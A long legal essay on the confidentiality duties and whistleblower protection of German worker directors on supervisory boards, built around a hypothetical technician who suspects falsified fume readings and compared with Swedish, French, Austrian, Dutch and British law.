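The safest course is to write to the external office and ask it to involve the regulator. The office must normally acknowledge the report within seven days and say what it is doing within three months, or six in extensive cases. It can demand information from the company, third parties and other authorities, and it can pass the matter to the responsible authority, but it cannot itself order better ventilation. People are breathing solvent fumes in the meantime, so the technician should describe the health risk on the first page. The office may give serious breaches priority but does not have to.

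The office must also keep her identity confidential, but this may not hide her for long, because only the people in the boardroom heard the remark.

### Whether the board must come first

It remains disputed whether a director, unlike an ordinary employee, must use the board's own procedures before going to an authority.

The wording of the new law suggests that worker directors may choose whether to report internally or externally first. The EU Directive lists supervisory board members alongside employees, the self-employed and volunteers, and allows all of them to report externally without first reporting internally. The German Bundestag's bill likewise described the two routes as equal. On this reading, the technician could write to the Federal Office of Justice on the evening of the board meeting.

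The argument for going to the board first is based on its members' powers. An employee who discovers falsified figures can do little except tell somebody, but a supervisory board member can call a meeting and vote for an investigation. Her duty of loyalty arguably requires her to try this before she involves the state. If members bypassed the board whenever they lost patience, managers would also have good reason to tell it less. The recommendation in section 7 to prefer internal reports and the Frankfurt court's emphasis on trust also support reporting to the board first.

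These are good reasons for a director to try the board first, but her protection does not depend on doing so. A judge who made it a condition would be adding a requirement that the Directive leaves out. A company cannot impose that condition either, because the Act makes agreements that restrict whistleblowers' rights ineffective, and the Directive also mentions company policies. If the board's rules of procedure require members to consult the chair before they contact an authority, the technician can ignore that rule when she makes a protected report.

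However, the Act frees a director only from liability for passing information on. She must still tell the board about a danger to the company, and under the Directive, national law still governs omissions unrelated to the report. A director could therefore make a lawful report and still breach her duty of care by not telling the rest of the board. The Frankfurt directors' silence towards their colleagues might count against them even now.

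The technician should therefore both report to an authority and tell the board. She can tell the board about the readings without mentioning her report to the authority. The order depends mainly on whether the evidence could be destroyed. If the chief executive could delete the instrument records, the technician has good reason to report to the authority first and call for a board meeting a few days later, once the authority has had a chance to ask for the records. If the records are safe, starting with the board may get the ventilation repaired sooner.

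Köstler advises worker directors to agree on a common approach rather than act alone. A joint report by several worker directors would make it harder for the company to single anyone out, but each additional person who knows about it could accidentally warn the chief executive.

### When a director may go public

The conditions for telling the press are much stricter. Under section 32 of the Act, a person must normally report to an external office first. They may go public if the office takes no suitable action within the time limit or does not tell them what action it has taken. A failed internal report is not enough, so even if the supervisory board votes to close the matter, the technician must normally still report to an external office before she calls a journalist.

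She can skip the external report if she has reasonable grounds to believe that one of several exceptions applies:

- The breach may pose an immediate or obvious danger to the public interest, for instance because of an emergency or a risk of irreversible harm.
- She has to fear retaliation if she reports externally.
- Somebody could suppress or destroy evidence, or the office could be colluding with the wrongdoer.
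- Other special circumstances make it unlikely that the office will act effectively.

The first exception might apply to the plant if the true readings were high enough to cause lasting illness. But the technician does not know the true readings, and the company might argue that a danger to 400 of its own workers is not yet a danger to the public interest. A court might well reject that callous argument. The technician's case would be stronger if she had seen the original data, or if the fumes also reached the houses next door.

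The exception for evidence can be read broadly, since almost any dishonest manager could destroy evidence. But the Directive mentions this risk only as an example of why a report to an authority might achieve little. The Federal Office of Justice can ask for the instrument records, whereas a newspaper article would mainly warn the chief executive that people were looking for them. Germany is allowed to protect whistleblowers more generously than the Directive requires, so a court could accept the broad reading, but relying on it would be a considerable risk for a director.

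### Heinisch and Halet

A director who falls outside the Act can still invoke freedom of expression under Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The two most important judgments here are *Heinisch v. Germany* (2011) and *Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023), both from the European Court of Human Rights.

Brigitte Heinisch, a geriatric nurse in Berlin, complained to her employer about understaffing. When little changed, she filed a criminal complaint accusing it of fraud. Prosecutors dropped the case and the employer dismissed her without notice. The German courts ultimately upheld the dismissal, but the European Court of Human Rights ruled that this had violated her freedom of expression.

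The court accepted that employees owe their employer loyalty, reserve and discretion, and that they should go public only as a last resort. It then weighed six matters:

- the public interest in the information
- whether she had a more discreet way of raising the problem
- whether the information was authentic
- her motives
- the harm to the employer
- the severity of the penalty

The public interest in failings in elderly care outweighed the company's interest in its reputation and business. But *Vortrag für den Arbeitskreis Arbeitsrecht am 21.05.2014* (2014), a lawyer's talk on employment law, suggested that Heinisch should perhaps have reported only to the police and the responsible authorities.

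Gerdemann treats the case as one of lawful misconduct, because the home met the minimum staffing rules of the time but its residents still suffered from poor care. He argues that the court ruled for Heinisch because society urgently needed to know about systematic failings, not because she had exposed a particular crime. This persuasively explains why the information mattered. But Heinisch had alleged fraud, so the judgment does not clearly show how the court would rule if nobody claimed that the employer had broken the law.

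Raphaël Halet worked for the accounting firm PwC in Luxembourg and gave a journalist confidential documents about multinational companies' legal tax arrangements. A Luxembourg court fined him €1,000 because it thought the documents added too little to the public debate to justify the harm to PwC. On 14 February 2023, in *Halet v. Luxembourg*, the Grand Chamber, the highest formation of the European Court of Human Rights, found that the conviction violated his freedom of expression.

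The Grand Chamber kept the six criteria and explained that three kinds of information can be of public interest: unlawful conduct, conduct that is legal but reprehensible, and matters that provoke a debate about whether the public is being harmed. The public interest is generally strongest for the first and weakest for the last. The court also accepted that someone who objects to an employer's normal and lawful business may have no sensible internal channel, and may then go directly to the media.

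A worker director cannot simply do what Halet did. He was an ordinary employee with no power over PwC's business, whereas a director can put an item on the supervisory board's agenda. A court would probably expect her to try that first. It might also expect more discretion from her because her position gives her access to confidential meetings.

### Three cases

The head of sales who bribed a foreign official is the simplest case, because every crime qualifies for reporting. Franzen lists corruption among the offences most relevant to companies. A worker director may send the payment records to the external office without the board's approval. She could not normally go straight to the press, since a payment made last year rarely creates an emergency.

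**A breach of EU product rules.** Suppose the company sells a corrosive drain cleaner that must have a child-resistant cap under EU law. Its own tests show that small children can open the cap, but the chief executive orders staff to ship the bottles anyway. Product safety is one of the fields listed in the Directive, so the director can make a protected report and need not show that anyone committed a crime. The EU's AI Act also applies the Directive to breaches of the Act.

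The director could also justify going public much sooner than in the bribery case. The bottles are already in people's kitchens and a child could lose an eye tomorrow, which is the kind of irreversible harm that the exception describes. She could publish the product's name and the defect, but she would have no reason to reveal the formula. If the cap met the legal standard and failed only a stricter one that the company had set for itself, the failure would not qualify, because it would breach only internal rules. She would then have to find some other rule that the company had broken.

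Suppose the chief executive persuades the other managers to reorganise the company. Only he can now authorise staff to override the emergency shutdown systems at any plant, only he chooses the head of internal audit, and only his office can edit the instrument records. The company's lawyers confirm that each change is legal, and the shareholder members of the supervisory board approve of the reorganisation because it saves money. The worker directors think that nobody could now stop the chief executive from running a plant dangerously, or even find out that he was.

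A report to the external office would not be protected, because the reorganisation is neither a crime nor punishable by a fine, and it breaks no rule in a listed field. The director might argue that the reorganisation defeats the purpose of the safety rules, because they assume that someone at the plant can stop a dangerous process. This argument could succeed if she found a specific rule to that effect, but a general fear that the chief executive will abuse his power is not enough.

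She would also keep her protection if she reasonably but wrongly believed that the Act covered the case. This rule helps careful directors least, because a director whose own lawyer has told her that the arrangement is legal can hardly claim to have reasonably believed otherwise.

Even some unlawful concentrations of control would fall outside the Whistleblower Protection Act. The Stock Corporation Act forbids a company to let one manager overrule the majority of the management board. A chief executive who acquired that power would be breaking company law, but the rule carries no criminal penalty, and the only general company-law field the Whistleblower Protection Act lists is shareholders' rights.

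Gerdemann considers the lack of protection for reporting serious but lawful wrongs a particular problem, because many important whistleblowers have exposed such wrongs. He includes Edward Snowden because, he says, most American lawyers thought the surveillance Snowden revealed was largely lawful. Heinisch and Halet support his point better than Snowden, whose case is a debatable example because a US appeals court ruled in 2015 that the statute did not allow the mass collection of telephone records.

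He also explains why the usual order of reporting fails in these cases. An authority generally has no power to act against something legal, so an external report is pointless. If the remedy is to change the law, the public is the only sensible recipient, but the Act puts the public last in the order of recipients a whistleblower may approach.

The governing parties had promised in their coalition agreement to cover serious misconduct that is formally legal. Gerdemann urged Parliament to keep this promise and to permit direct publication where the information is fundamentally important to a democratic society. Instead of "misconduct", the word used in the Trade Secrets Act, he preferred a neutral term for a serious wrong, because there may be no guilty individual, for instance when a badly designed algorithm threatens people's fundamental rights.

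Critics feared that people would use such a vague category as a political weapon. Gerdemann replied that this had not happened in any country and that the two restrictions, seriousness and fundamental importance, would contain the risk. Parliament did not adopt his proposal. He had warned that leaving it out might even weaken the existing protection, because courts could infer that disclosures outside the Act deserve less protection.

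His proposal might not have protected the technician's colleagues in the third case, because the internal organisation of one chemicals company is hardly of fundamental importance to democracy. It might be if the company supplied most of a country's drinking-water chemicals. The colleagues could still have reported the problem internally as a serious wrong, but the supervisory board already knew about it and had approved it.

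They are left with the board's own procedures, the Trade Secrets Act exception and Article 10. The last two depend on a judge's assessment after the disclosure, and that can take years. Halet gave the journalist the documents in 2012 and won in 2023. A cautious director would probably wait until the chief executive used his new powers to break the law, because she could then make a protected report. By then he would control the audit department and the instrument records, so she might never find out that he had broken the law.

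## Penalties for breaking secrecy and protection against them

If the technician tells someone she should not have told, and whistleblower law does not cover her, the company has five possible responses. The chief executive she suspects leads the management board, which can start four of them:

| Consequence | Who starts it | What they must show |
|---|---|---|
| Injunction | Management board | Reason to fear a breach or a repetition |
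| Damages | Management board | A breach that caused a loss; the director must then show that she took proper care |
| Prosecution | Public prosecutor, if the management board applies for it | Intentional disclosure of a company secret |
| Removal from the board | Supervisory board, by applying to the local court | Serious cause |
| Dismissal from the job | Management board, as employer | A culpable and sufficiently serious breach of the employment contract |

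### Injunctions, damages and prosecution

The company can ask for an injunction before it has lost anything, even if the director is not at fault. If the management board learned that the technician meant to describe the readings to the works council in two days, it could ask a court for an urgent order to stop her. But companies more often learn of a disclosure afterwards, when the information may no longer be secret. The Stuttgart court raised this objection in the case of the director who had spoken at staff meetings. A court should refuse to forbid a protected report.

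A director owes damages only if there was a financial loss and she was at fault, which includes being negligent. Köstler describes a negligent director as one who gave little thought to the duty or did not seek expert advice. The director has to prove that she took care, so the technician's record of her conversation with a lawyer could be her best evidence.

If she tells a staff meeting about the readings and a customer then cancels a €3 million contract, the company must show that her words caused the cancellation. She could reply that the customer left because the company had deceived a regulator, and that the deception would have come out anyway. The Stock Corporation Act does not cap what she owes if she loses, however little she earns.

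An offence under section 404 of the Act requires intent, so a director who accidentally leaves a folder on a train does not commit one. The maximum sentence is one year in prison, or two if the company is listed. It rises to two years, or three at a listed company, if the director acted for payment or intended to enrich or harm somebody. In each case the court can impose a fine instead. *§ 85 Breach of confidentiality*, the parallel provision in the statute on private limited companies, sets the maximum at one year, or two if the director acted for payment or with such an intention.

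The higher maximum penalty could matter to a director who wants to bring down a chief executive. A prosecutor might argue that she intended to harm him. She could answer that she wanted to stop the deception and that he would face only the lawful consequences of his conduct. Her motives do not affect her protection under the Whistleblower Protection Act, but they could affect her sentence if the Act does not protect her.

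Prosecutors can act only if the company applies for prosecution. The supervisory board can apply when a manager betrays a secret, and the managers can apply when a supervisory board member betrays one. The chief executive could therefore help decide whether to seek the prosecution of a board member who exposed him. He would also have a reason not to seek it, since the prosecutor would want to know what the secret was.

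### Removal for serious cause

Under section 103 of the Stock Corporation Act, the local court must remove a supervisory board member if there is serious cause relating to that person. The *Act on the Co-determination of Employees* applies this rule to worker directors too. According to the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, the Federal Court of Justice has confirmed that the supervisory board must apply for the removal and must first pass a valid resolution to do so. The managers cannot apply themselves.

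A simple majority is enough for that resolution. If all eight shareholder members wanted to remove the technician and all eight worker directors opposed it, the chair's second vote could break the tie. If the technician could not vote on her own case, she would lose by eight votes to seven. The worker directors could do the same to a shareholder member only if that member was also barred from voting. Whether or not a worker director can vote on her own case, a united shareholder side can bring her before the court, so her protection depends largely on what the court accepts as serious cause.

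Köstler argues for a high threshold for removing board members. When Parliament drafted the rule for the 1965 Act, the stated aim was to remove members whose grossly disloyal conduct had made them intolerable to the company. He adds that worker directors are always in the minority, so removal must be a last resort. Norton Rose Fulbright describes a case that would easily meet his threshold, in which the Federal Court of Justice said that a court could remove a member who persistently boycotted meetings and left the board unable to take decisions.

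A leak is harder to judge because a single disclosure does not necessarily stop the board from working. In a decision published in 1985 (ZIP 1985, 1139), the local court in Munich considered a worker director who had leaked information at several staff meetings. The court counted in the director's favour that the information had gone only to people within the company, and that the director also belonged to the works council and could in principle feel particularly called to look after employees' interests.

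The size of the audience matters because it affects the harm. Employees can use news about their plant without passing it to a competitor, and a director who tells them is less plainly trying to hurt the company than one who calls a newspaper. Telling employees is therefore less serious than going directly to the press, even though news shared with a few thousand people may reach a journalist the same evening. That risk is still a good reason to treat the disclosure as a breach.

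The court's other point fits less well with the strict separation between the works council and the supervisory board, because it lets a council seat help a director after she has spoken, even though the seat gave her no extra freedom to speak. The best answer is that the separation determines whether she broke the rules, and the court can then consider how her dual role led her to do so. It can find that she confused two loyalties and still conclude that she is fit to stay on the board.

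The Stuttgart court was stricter in 2006. It removed the director who had told the works council about the takeover, even though a works council is a smaller audience than a staff meeting. The technician therefore cannot count on the Munich approach. It would help her most if she had told only people affected by the fumes and had said nothing about the chief executive.

### Losing the job as well as the seat

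Most shareholder members earn their living elsewhere, and union representatives usually draw their salary from the union, so both normally keep their main income if a court removes them from the board. Six of the eight worker directors on the technician's board are employees of the company, so the managers they oversee can try to dismiss them. Leuchters and Gieseke note that these members have obligations to the company through both their office and their employment contracts.

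According to a headnote kept by the OGH, the Federal Labour Court held on 4 April 1974 that an objective breach of secrecy does not normally justify dismissing a worker director, with or without notice. The employee must also be at fault. The court saw no fault as long as it remained unclear how far a worker director's duty of secrecy extended.

That defence is weaker today. The Bayer judgment clarified much of the duty a year later, and since 2008 a worker director can hardly claim that nobody could know whether the duty applies towards the works council. The defence would still be somewhat plausible for a director who revealed an offence, because lawyers still disagree about whether a company can have a protected interest in hiding one. Even then, a director who had not sought advice would struggle to show that she was blameless.

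Köstler reports that courts and legal writers accept that the same act can breach both board duty and the employment contract. He objects that this artificially splits a single event in two. He treats the 1974 decision as support for the split, although its headnote leaves open whether a breach of board duty is also a breach of the employment contract. A company could reply that a board seat should not protect an employee from dismissal for something that would get any colleague dismissed.

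In August 1974, the Federal Labour Court made a similar ruling on works councillors, which the legal publisher Haufe reproduces. Misconduct in council work justifies dismissal without notice only if the councillor also seriously violated the employment contract, and judges must apply a strict standard.

One way to apply this distinction to worker directors is to ask whether an employee without a board seat would have broken their contract by doing the same thing. Any employee who sold a production recipe to a competitor would have broken theirs. Disclosing how another director voted is different, because only someone with access to the board's discussions could do it and it mainly harms the board's work.

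The case of the fume readings is less clear. Employees generally have to keep their employer's business secrets, but the technician learned about the alterations as a board member, not through her laboratory work. If the company tried to dismiss her, she could argue that she had broken only her duty as a board member, for which a court could remove her from the board.

Köstler knows of two cases in which labour courts allowed a company to dismiss a worker director. In one, the director had passed on confidential papers to disparage the chair of the management board. In the other, the director sought personal gain by telling a friend who was a property broker which land the company wanted to buy. The second case is clear-cut, since any employee could expect dismissal for doing the same.

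The other case should make the technician cautious, because her papers may also disgrace a chief executive. She can distinguish her case from that one more easily if she discloses only the altered readings and leaves out his salary, his private life and her opinion of him.

The risk of a repeat breach also counts. In the takeover case, the Federal Labour Court saw no such risk once the director had lost the board seat. Losing the seat may therefore help a director keep their job as an employee. A company that wants both to remove a director from the board and to dismiss them has to explain why an employee who no longer receives board papers still poses a risk.

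A director can also risk her job by trying to preserve evidence. In 2024 a Bavarian court found that a manager who forwarded work emails to a private account had not breached the Stock Corporation Act's secrecy rule, because nobody else had received the secrets. But it said such conduct could breach the manager's duty to obey the law and justify dismissal without notice. An employee's duties differ from a manager's, but a worker director should still ask her lawyer before sending board papers to her own account.

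### What protects the job

Köstler notes that the co-determination laws do not expressly protect worker directors as such from dismissal. The laws do forbid a company to disadvantage worker directors because of their board work, and this ban covers their careers. Section 26 of the Act on the Co-determination of Employees also forbids anyone to obstruct that work. The technician could rely on the ban on disadvantage if her manager moved her to permanent night shifts after she called for an investigation.

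The ban helps less after an actual breach, because the company will say it is punishing the leak, not the board work. This is plausible if the company has dismissed other employees for similar leaks, but less so if managers ignored earlier leaks to the financial press and acted only when the technician mentioned the chief executive.

Her works council seat gives her much stronger protection. The company normally cannot give a works councillor ordinary notice during the term of office or for a year afterwards. To dismiss her without notice, the company must first obtain the council's consent or a court order replacing it, so she remains employed while the case continues.

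Court cases over dismissing a works councillor without the council's consent can take years. Omnilex's *Außerordentliche Kündigung gegenüber Betriebsratsmitglied* (2011), a court decision in a legal database, concerns an employer that wanted to do this. The labour court in Hanover ruled in May 2007 and the regional labour court in August 2009. In January 2011 the Federal Labour Court sent the case back for another hearing.

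This protection depends on the works council seat, so worker directors who did the same thing can be protected very differently. If the technician and a colleague from the executive staff together told a union official about the readings, the company would need consent to dismiss the technician but not her colleague, because executive staff cannot sit on the works council.

### Whether removal counts as retaliation

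The Whistleblower Protection Act also protects a director who has made a protected report. It prohibits reprisals, defined as work-related acts or omissions that respond to the report and cause, or may cause, an unjustified disadvantage. If the technician suffers a disadvantage at work after reporting and says that the report was the reason, the law presumes that she is right unless the company proves otherwise.

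A dismissal in response to the report would clearly be a reprisal. It is unclear whether an attempt to remove her from the board would also be one. The EU Directive supports a broad reading, since it expressly protects supervisory board members and its list of reprisals gives only examples. If removal did not count, the ban would do little to protect a union representative, who has no job at the company and whose board seat is the main thing the company can try to take away.

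The opposing argument is that a board seat is an elected office, not part of an occupation. A court must also approve the removal, and a disadvantage a court imposes for serious cause is hard to call unjustified. But the ban also covers attempted and threatened reprisals. The supervisory board's application for removal could therefore be a reprisal even if the court rejected it, and so could a chair's warning that the board would apply unless the technician withdrew her report.

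Often the court would not need to settle this. A protected report does not violate the duty of secrecy, so it cannot be the serious cause for removal. The company would have to rely on other conduct, most likely that she had not informed the rest of the board, which was the complaint against the two directors in the Frankfurt case. If removal can be a reprisal, the company would then have to prove that it acted because of her silence toward the board and not because of her report. Otherwise, she would have to defend herself without the presumption that she was removed for reporting.

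### Why there are so few cases

Companies have rarely used these penalties. Writing in 2010, Köstler could find no judgment awarding damages against a supervisory board member for breaking secrecy and knew of no prosecution. He counted only two removal cases against worker directors before 2006, in Munich and Frankfurt. The Stuttgart case was the third. Labour courts also allowed two dismissals, and the Federal Labour Court rejected another in 2008.

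Nobody seems to have published a comparable count since. Neither of the recent decisions, on boycotting meetings and on forwarding emails, involved a worker director who had revealed a secret. Still, the earlier numbers are tiny compared with the number of seats for worker directors. In 2022, the 656 companies with half-and-half boards had at least 3,900 such seats in total.

Compliance probably explains some of this. Union training and guides like Köstler's teach new members to be careful, and many board papers would interest few people outside the company. But compliance cannot explain all of it, because Köstler remarks that newspapers often report board matters as fact before the supervisory board has met. The government commission of 2001 was worried enough about leaks to propose a tougher criminal penalty for them. Some of those leaks may have come from managers, shareholder members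 or their staff, so they do not show that worker directors talk more than anyone else.

The removal cases suggest that companies mostly act when they already know who spoke. In these cases, the directors had addressed staff meetings, contacted an authority or told a works council. Someone who quietly calls a journalist is much harder to identify, because dozens of people may have seen the same document. The few people who end up in court may therefore have been more open about their disclosures than those who were never caught.

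Even when a company knows who spoke, it may have little to gain from suing. It would have to explain in court why the information was secret and what harm the disclosure did, which could draw more attention to the information. An employee probably could not pay for a large loss. The shareholder members must also keep working with the other worker directors, who may see a lawsuit as an attack on all of them. A private warning or a quiet resignation avoids these problems and does not appear in the law reports.

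The record is therefore a poor guide to the technician's own risk. Few people heard the audit head's remark, and everyone on the board would know that she had asked about it. A company that would overlook a leaked investment plan might not overlook an accusation against its chief executive. If he is guilty, he has a strong personal reason to want her gone, but a court case could expose the original instrument records.

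## How other countries treat the same disclosures

If her company were Swedish or French, the technician would have other people to turn to and a mistake might have milder consequences for her, but her basic duties would hardly change. *Board level employee representation in Europe* (Munkholm, 2018), an overview for the European Commission, found that in most countries that have worker directors, they have the same duties and liability as directors elected by shareholders. Countries differ more on who decides what is confidential, whom the director may tell, what other offices she may hold, and whether whistleblower law covers her.

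| Country | Who or what makes information confidential | May a union or works council hear it? | May the director hold office there? | Does whistleblower law cover board members? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Risk of harm to the company; the board can add stricter rules | By custom, the union's own board may | Yes, local unions appoint the directors | Yes |
| Norway | Duty of loyalty; the board can add rules | No general release | Yes | Only those who are also employees |
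| Austria | Risk of harm to the company | No express release | The director must be a works councillor | Yes |
| France | The chair, if the information is confidential by nature | The works council has its own delegate at board meetings | No | Yes |
| Netherlands | Duties of the office; the board can add rules | No general release | Not in the company, nor as staff of a union that bargains with it | Yes |
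| Slovenia | The company, within statutory limits | Disputed | Yes | Yes |
| United Kingdom | Case law and contract | No general release | Yes | Only those who count as "workers" |

Much of the comparative research comes from the European Trade Union Institute, the research centre of the European Trade Union Confederation. *Confidentiality of information and worker participation* (Parker, 2024) covers Sweden, Slovenia and the United Kingdom, and argues that shareholder interests should not take priority over worker participation. *Revisiting worker representation on boards* (Lafuente, 2025) studies ten other countries where worker seats on boards are rare, weak or under threat. A senior official of the confederation wrote its foreword. These union ties matter more for complaints that companies overuse secrecy than for descriptions of statutes, which anyone can check.

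### Who decides what is confidential

Swedish unions give worker directors advice that would conflict with German law. In *Handbok 2026 Bolagsstyrelseledamot* (2026), PTK, an alliance of white-collar unions, tells them that they have no statutory duty of silence and may judge for themselves with whom to discuss a matter. Parker's handbook contradicts itself on this point, but an unofficial English translation of the Government of Sweden's *Board Representation (Private Sector Employees) Act (1987:1245)* (1987) contains no secrecy clause.

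Swedish directors' freedom to disclose is limited because they must not harm the company, and a director who causes a loss intentionally or negligently can owe damages. PTK also warns that boards often agree on stricter secrecy in their rules of procedure. According to Parker, a director who voted against such a rule must still follow it, though she can ask the board for permission to inform her union. German worker directors start with less freedom, but the Bayer judgment prevents a majority from widening their duty of secrecy in this way.

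France's Commercial Code requires directors to be discreet about information only if it is confidential by nature and the chair has presented it as confidential. A French technician could argue that the remark about the fume readings never met the second condition, because the chair moved on to the next item without calling it confidential. She would still owe the company loyalty, so this would not free her to call a newspaper. The rule works awkwardly in the many French companies where one person is both chair and chief executive, because a chief executive suspected of misconduct can present the suspicion as confidential.

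Austrian law uses a test of harm much like German law's, but *Zur Verschwiegenheitspflicht entsendeter Aufsichtsratmitglieder*, an Austrian legal commentary, interprets harm broadly. Its definition includes damage to cooperation within and between the boards, particularly to managers' willingness to share information. Managers rarely welcome disclosure of what they tell the board, so this reading could cover almost every board discussion.

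Some countries have done more than Germany to settle whether wrongdoing can be secret. Sweden's Trade Secrets Act of 2018 excludes information about crimes and other serious wrongdoing from its definition of a trade secret. Parker reports a similar limit in Slovenia, where companies decide largely for themselves, by written decision, what counts as a trade secret, but cannot include breaches of the law or of good business practice. English judges have refused to protect confidences about serious wrongdoing since the nineteenth century.

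But as in Germany, a director's duty of confidentiality covers more than trade secrets, so these rules would not allow the technician to repeat what her colleagues said about the readings.

### Union and works council office

Sweden does little to separate the union from the company's board. Local unions that have a collective agreement with the company appoint the worker directors and, PTK notes, can replace them at any time. No statute specifies what these directors may tell the union. According to Parker, custom allows them to inform the union's board, but not ordinary members or other employees, and those they inform take on the same duty of confidentiality.

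This custom resembles the Danish Supreme Court's approach in the RealDanmark case. At listed companies, EU law on inside information limits the custom in the same way. Parker suggests that a worker director can agree with the chair on how much to share. That works for a restructuring plan, but the technician could hardly seek such an agreement from a chair who had ignored the audit head's remark.

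The Swedish union can also ask the company for the exposure records. Under Sweden's co-determination law, an employer must let a union with a collective agreement examine documents as far as it needs them to protect its members' common interests. If they cannot agree on whether the union must keep the information confidential, the employer must take the matter to the Labour Court within ten days of the negotiations, or the duty of confidentiality lapses.

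According to Parker, a Swedish company cannot dismiss a worker director for breaching confidentiality, because doing so could violate freedom of association. The director may still have to pay damages. In Slovenia, a company can dismiss a worker director during their term of office, or in the year after it, only with the consent of the works council, the union or the employees who elected them. But this rule protects only directors who have acted lawfully, and Parker doubts that someone who had disclosed board information could rely on it.

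Slovenian worker directors also receive conflicting advice about whom to tell. The association of works councils recommends that they share board information with the council, except for the most sensitive matters, such as an unannounced takeover. The Slovenian Directors' Association has issued its own recommendations. Interviews suggest that some worker directors are reluctant to share much.

In Austria, the works council fills a third of the supervisory board's seats with its own members, so the technician would have to be on both bodies. No statute expressly lets her tell the council what she hears on the board. In OGH (1991), a works council delegate planned to ask the Chamber of Labour, the statutory body that represents employees, to explain an audit report. The auditor wanted to withhold the report because showing it to the chamber might harm the company. Austria's Supreme Court rejected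 this objection, but only because an auditor has no authority to assert the company's interest in secrecy. It did not rule that the delegate was free to show the report to the chamber.

**France's separation of mandates.** French law takes the opposite approach and bars a worker director from being a union delegate or a member of the works council. Anyone who holds such an office when elected to the board must give it up within eight days. If the technician chose the board seat, she would no longer have to remember which role she was in, but she would lose her place in the meeting where colleagues discuss the air at the plant.

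The French works council loses less than the director does, because it sends a delegate to board meetings who can speak but not vote. If the delegate was in the room, a council member has already heard the remark, though the delegate must also be discreet. French law also protects the director's job even though she has no works council seat, since the company needs the labour inspector's permission to dismiss her. In Germany, the technician has comparable protection only because she is a works councillor.

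The Netherlands separates the roles even more strictly. The works council can recommend candidates for up to a third of the supervisory board, but the candidates can't be employees of the company or staff of a union that bargains with it. According to worker-participation.eu, the institute's website on the subject, these directors have no direct connection with the employees or their unions. A Dutch director would have no job at the company to lose if she accused the chief executive. She would also know much less about the plant than an employee, and might not realise that a remark about solvent readings mattered.

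### Subjects that Swedish worker directors may not discuss

Section 14 of Sweden's Board Representation Act bars worker directors from taking part in matters concerning collective agreements or industrial action, or in others where a union at the workplace has a material interest that may conflict with the company's. This is partly why Sweden can let union officials sit on boards. A director who is absent when the board sets its limit for the next pay rise does not learn the limit, and so does not have to keep it secret from the union's negotiators.

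The last category could keep the technician out of some discussions. Suppose the union demands compensation for the 400 people exposed to the fumes. The board can reasonably discuss its legal defence without her, because the union would benefit from knowing how much the company is prepared to pay. But the company and the union should both want to know what the true readings were and whether the chief executive had them altered. A chair who used section 14 to exclude her from that discussion would be applying the rule too broadly. The chair would have a better case if the union was already threatening to stop work over the air, because those facts would then be relevant to industrial action.

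The exclusion therefore works best if the board splits the agenda item in two. The worker directors can join the discussion of the evidence and the chief executive's conduct, then leave before the board discusses the union's claim.

Sweden also restricts worker directors in companies with aims such as shaping political opinion. They may discuss the organisation's goals and direction but may not take part in deciding them. Germany goes further and exempts many comparable companies from its 1976 Act altogether.

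### One board instead of two

Swedish, Norwegian and British companies have a single board, which sets the company's direction and oversees the executives. A worker director on a single board often serves alongside the person she may need to accuse of misconduct. French and Slovenian companies can choose between one board and two. Austrian stock corporations and most large Dutch companies have two.

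A worker director on a single board also learns of plans earlier, because the board often discusses a proposal before it is decided, whereas a German supervisory board may hear about a decision only when the managers report on it. In Sweden, one worker director may also take part when selected directors or company officers prepare a matter for the board. Suppose the chief executive proposes to "recalibrate" last year's fume readings before sending them to the regulator. A director who hears this in time can ask for the original data and may prevent the deception.

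In return, she shares responsibility for more decisions. PTK advises that only a formal reservation in the minutes frees a director from legal responsibility for a decision, and that missing the meeting does not. It cites the Swedish company Fermenta, which for almost three years released far more environmentally harmful substances than its permit allowed. All the directors knew, and a court fined the whole board, including the worker directors. A Swedish technician who kept quiet about altered emissions figures might therefore be punished herself.

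A single board also makes it harder to discuss a suspicion privately. On a German supervisory board, the technician can ask for a meeting without the managers, but a chief executive who is a full director normally receives the same papers and invitations as the other directors. Swedish law keeps directors out of matters in which their interests may conflict with the company's, which should exclude a chief executive from a discussion of their own misconduct. However, somebody has to raise the subject before the board can apply the rule, and by then the chief executive may know enough to start deleting files. The technician would do better to speak privately to non-executive directors first.

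PTK also recommends that worker directors check with the chief executive after each meeting, so that both give the staff the same account. This is sensible after an ordinary meeting, but it would let a chief executive suspected of misconduct influence what the worker director tells the staff about it.

Any Swedish director can demand a board meeting, and a chair who refuses to call one commits an offence. A chair who does not give every director a proper chance to consider a matter faces the same penalties. In a 1999 case, two courts fined the chair of Stockholm's public transport company because some directors had learned of the planned sale of its metro subsidiary only about an hour before the vote.

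In Slovenian companies with more than 500 employees, staff can also have a representative among the executives. That person would learn of misconduct even earlier, but would have to report on close colleagues and might share responsibility for what they did.

### What whistleblower law adds

National statutes differ in how clearly they extend the EU Directive's protection to board members. According to Parker, the Swedish act of 2021 covers members of administrative, management and supervisory bodies. Denmark's act, published in Lovtidende (2021), also names them, so a Danish director does not have to argue about whether a board seat is an occupation, as a German director might.

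The Swedish act, printed in the official statute book Svensk författningssamling (2021), also goes beyond breaches of the law to cover work-related misconduct that the public has an interest in knowing about. France protects people who report a threat or harm to the general interest. These rules could help a director who reports the chief executive for lawfully taking sole control of the emergency systems, a case the German Act does not cover. The director would still have to explain why the danger concerned the public and why the report was more than a disagreement about how to run the company.

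Swedish law also lets a person consult their union before reporting misconduct. This could solve much of the technician's problem, because she could discuss the evidence with someone she trusts before deciding whether to contact an authority.

Austria's law also names board members, but it covers fewer subjects. It applies to listed fields such as product safety and environmental protection, and to certain corruption offences. A director could report a bribe under it, but generally not a chief executive's theft from the company.

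Norway, which is outside the EU, protects employees and agency workers but not directors as such. Its worker directors are normally employees, so they have some protection through their jobs. The rules also cover breaches of ethical norms with broad support in society, so they can cover conduct that is legal.

### Directors and "workers" in the United Kingdom

British law gives employees no right to board seats, and only a handful of companies have created them voluntarily. The UK Corporate Governance Code suggests a director from the workforce as one of several ways for listed companies to hear from their staff. Such a director has the same seven duties under the Companies Act 2006 as everybody else on the board:

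- to act within their powers
- to promote the success of the company
- to exercise independent judgement
- to exercise reasonable care, skill and diligence
- to avoid conflicts of interest
- not to accept benefits from third parties
- to declare any interest in a proposed transaction

British directors must promote the company's success for the benefit of the shareholders as a whole, while having regard to other matters, including employees' interests, the environment and the company's reputation. This duty is close to the shareholder-centred reading of the German company interest. A technician on a British board could argue that deceiving a regulator would damage the company in the long run and that a careful director would want to stop it, but not that the health of 400 workers was an equal aim of the company.

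The list contains no separate duty of secrecy. Judges derive one mainly from the law on confidences and from directors' loyalty to the company, and a director's contract may add to it. The duty of independent judgement prevents a union from giving a director orders.

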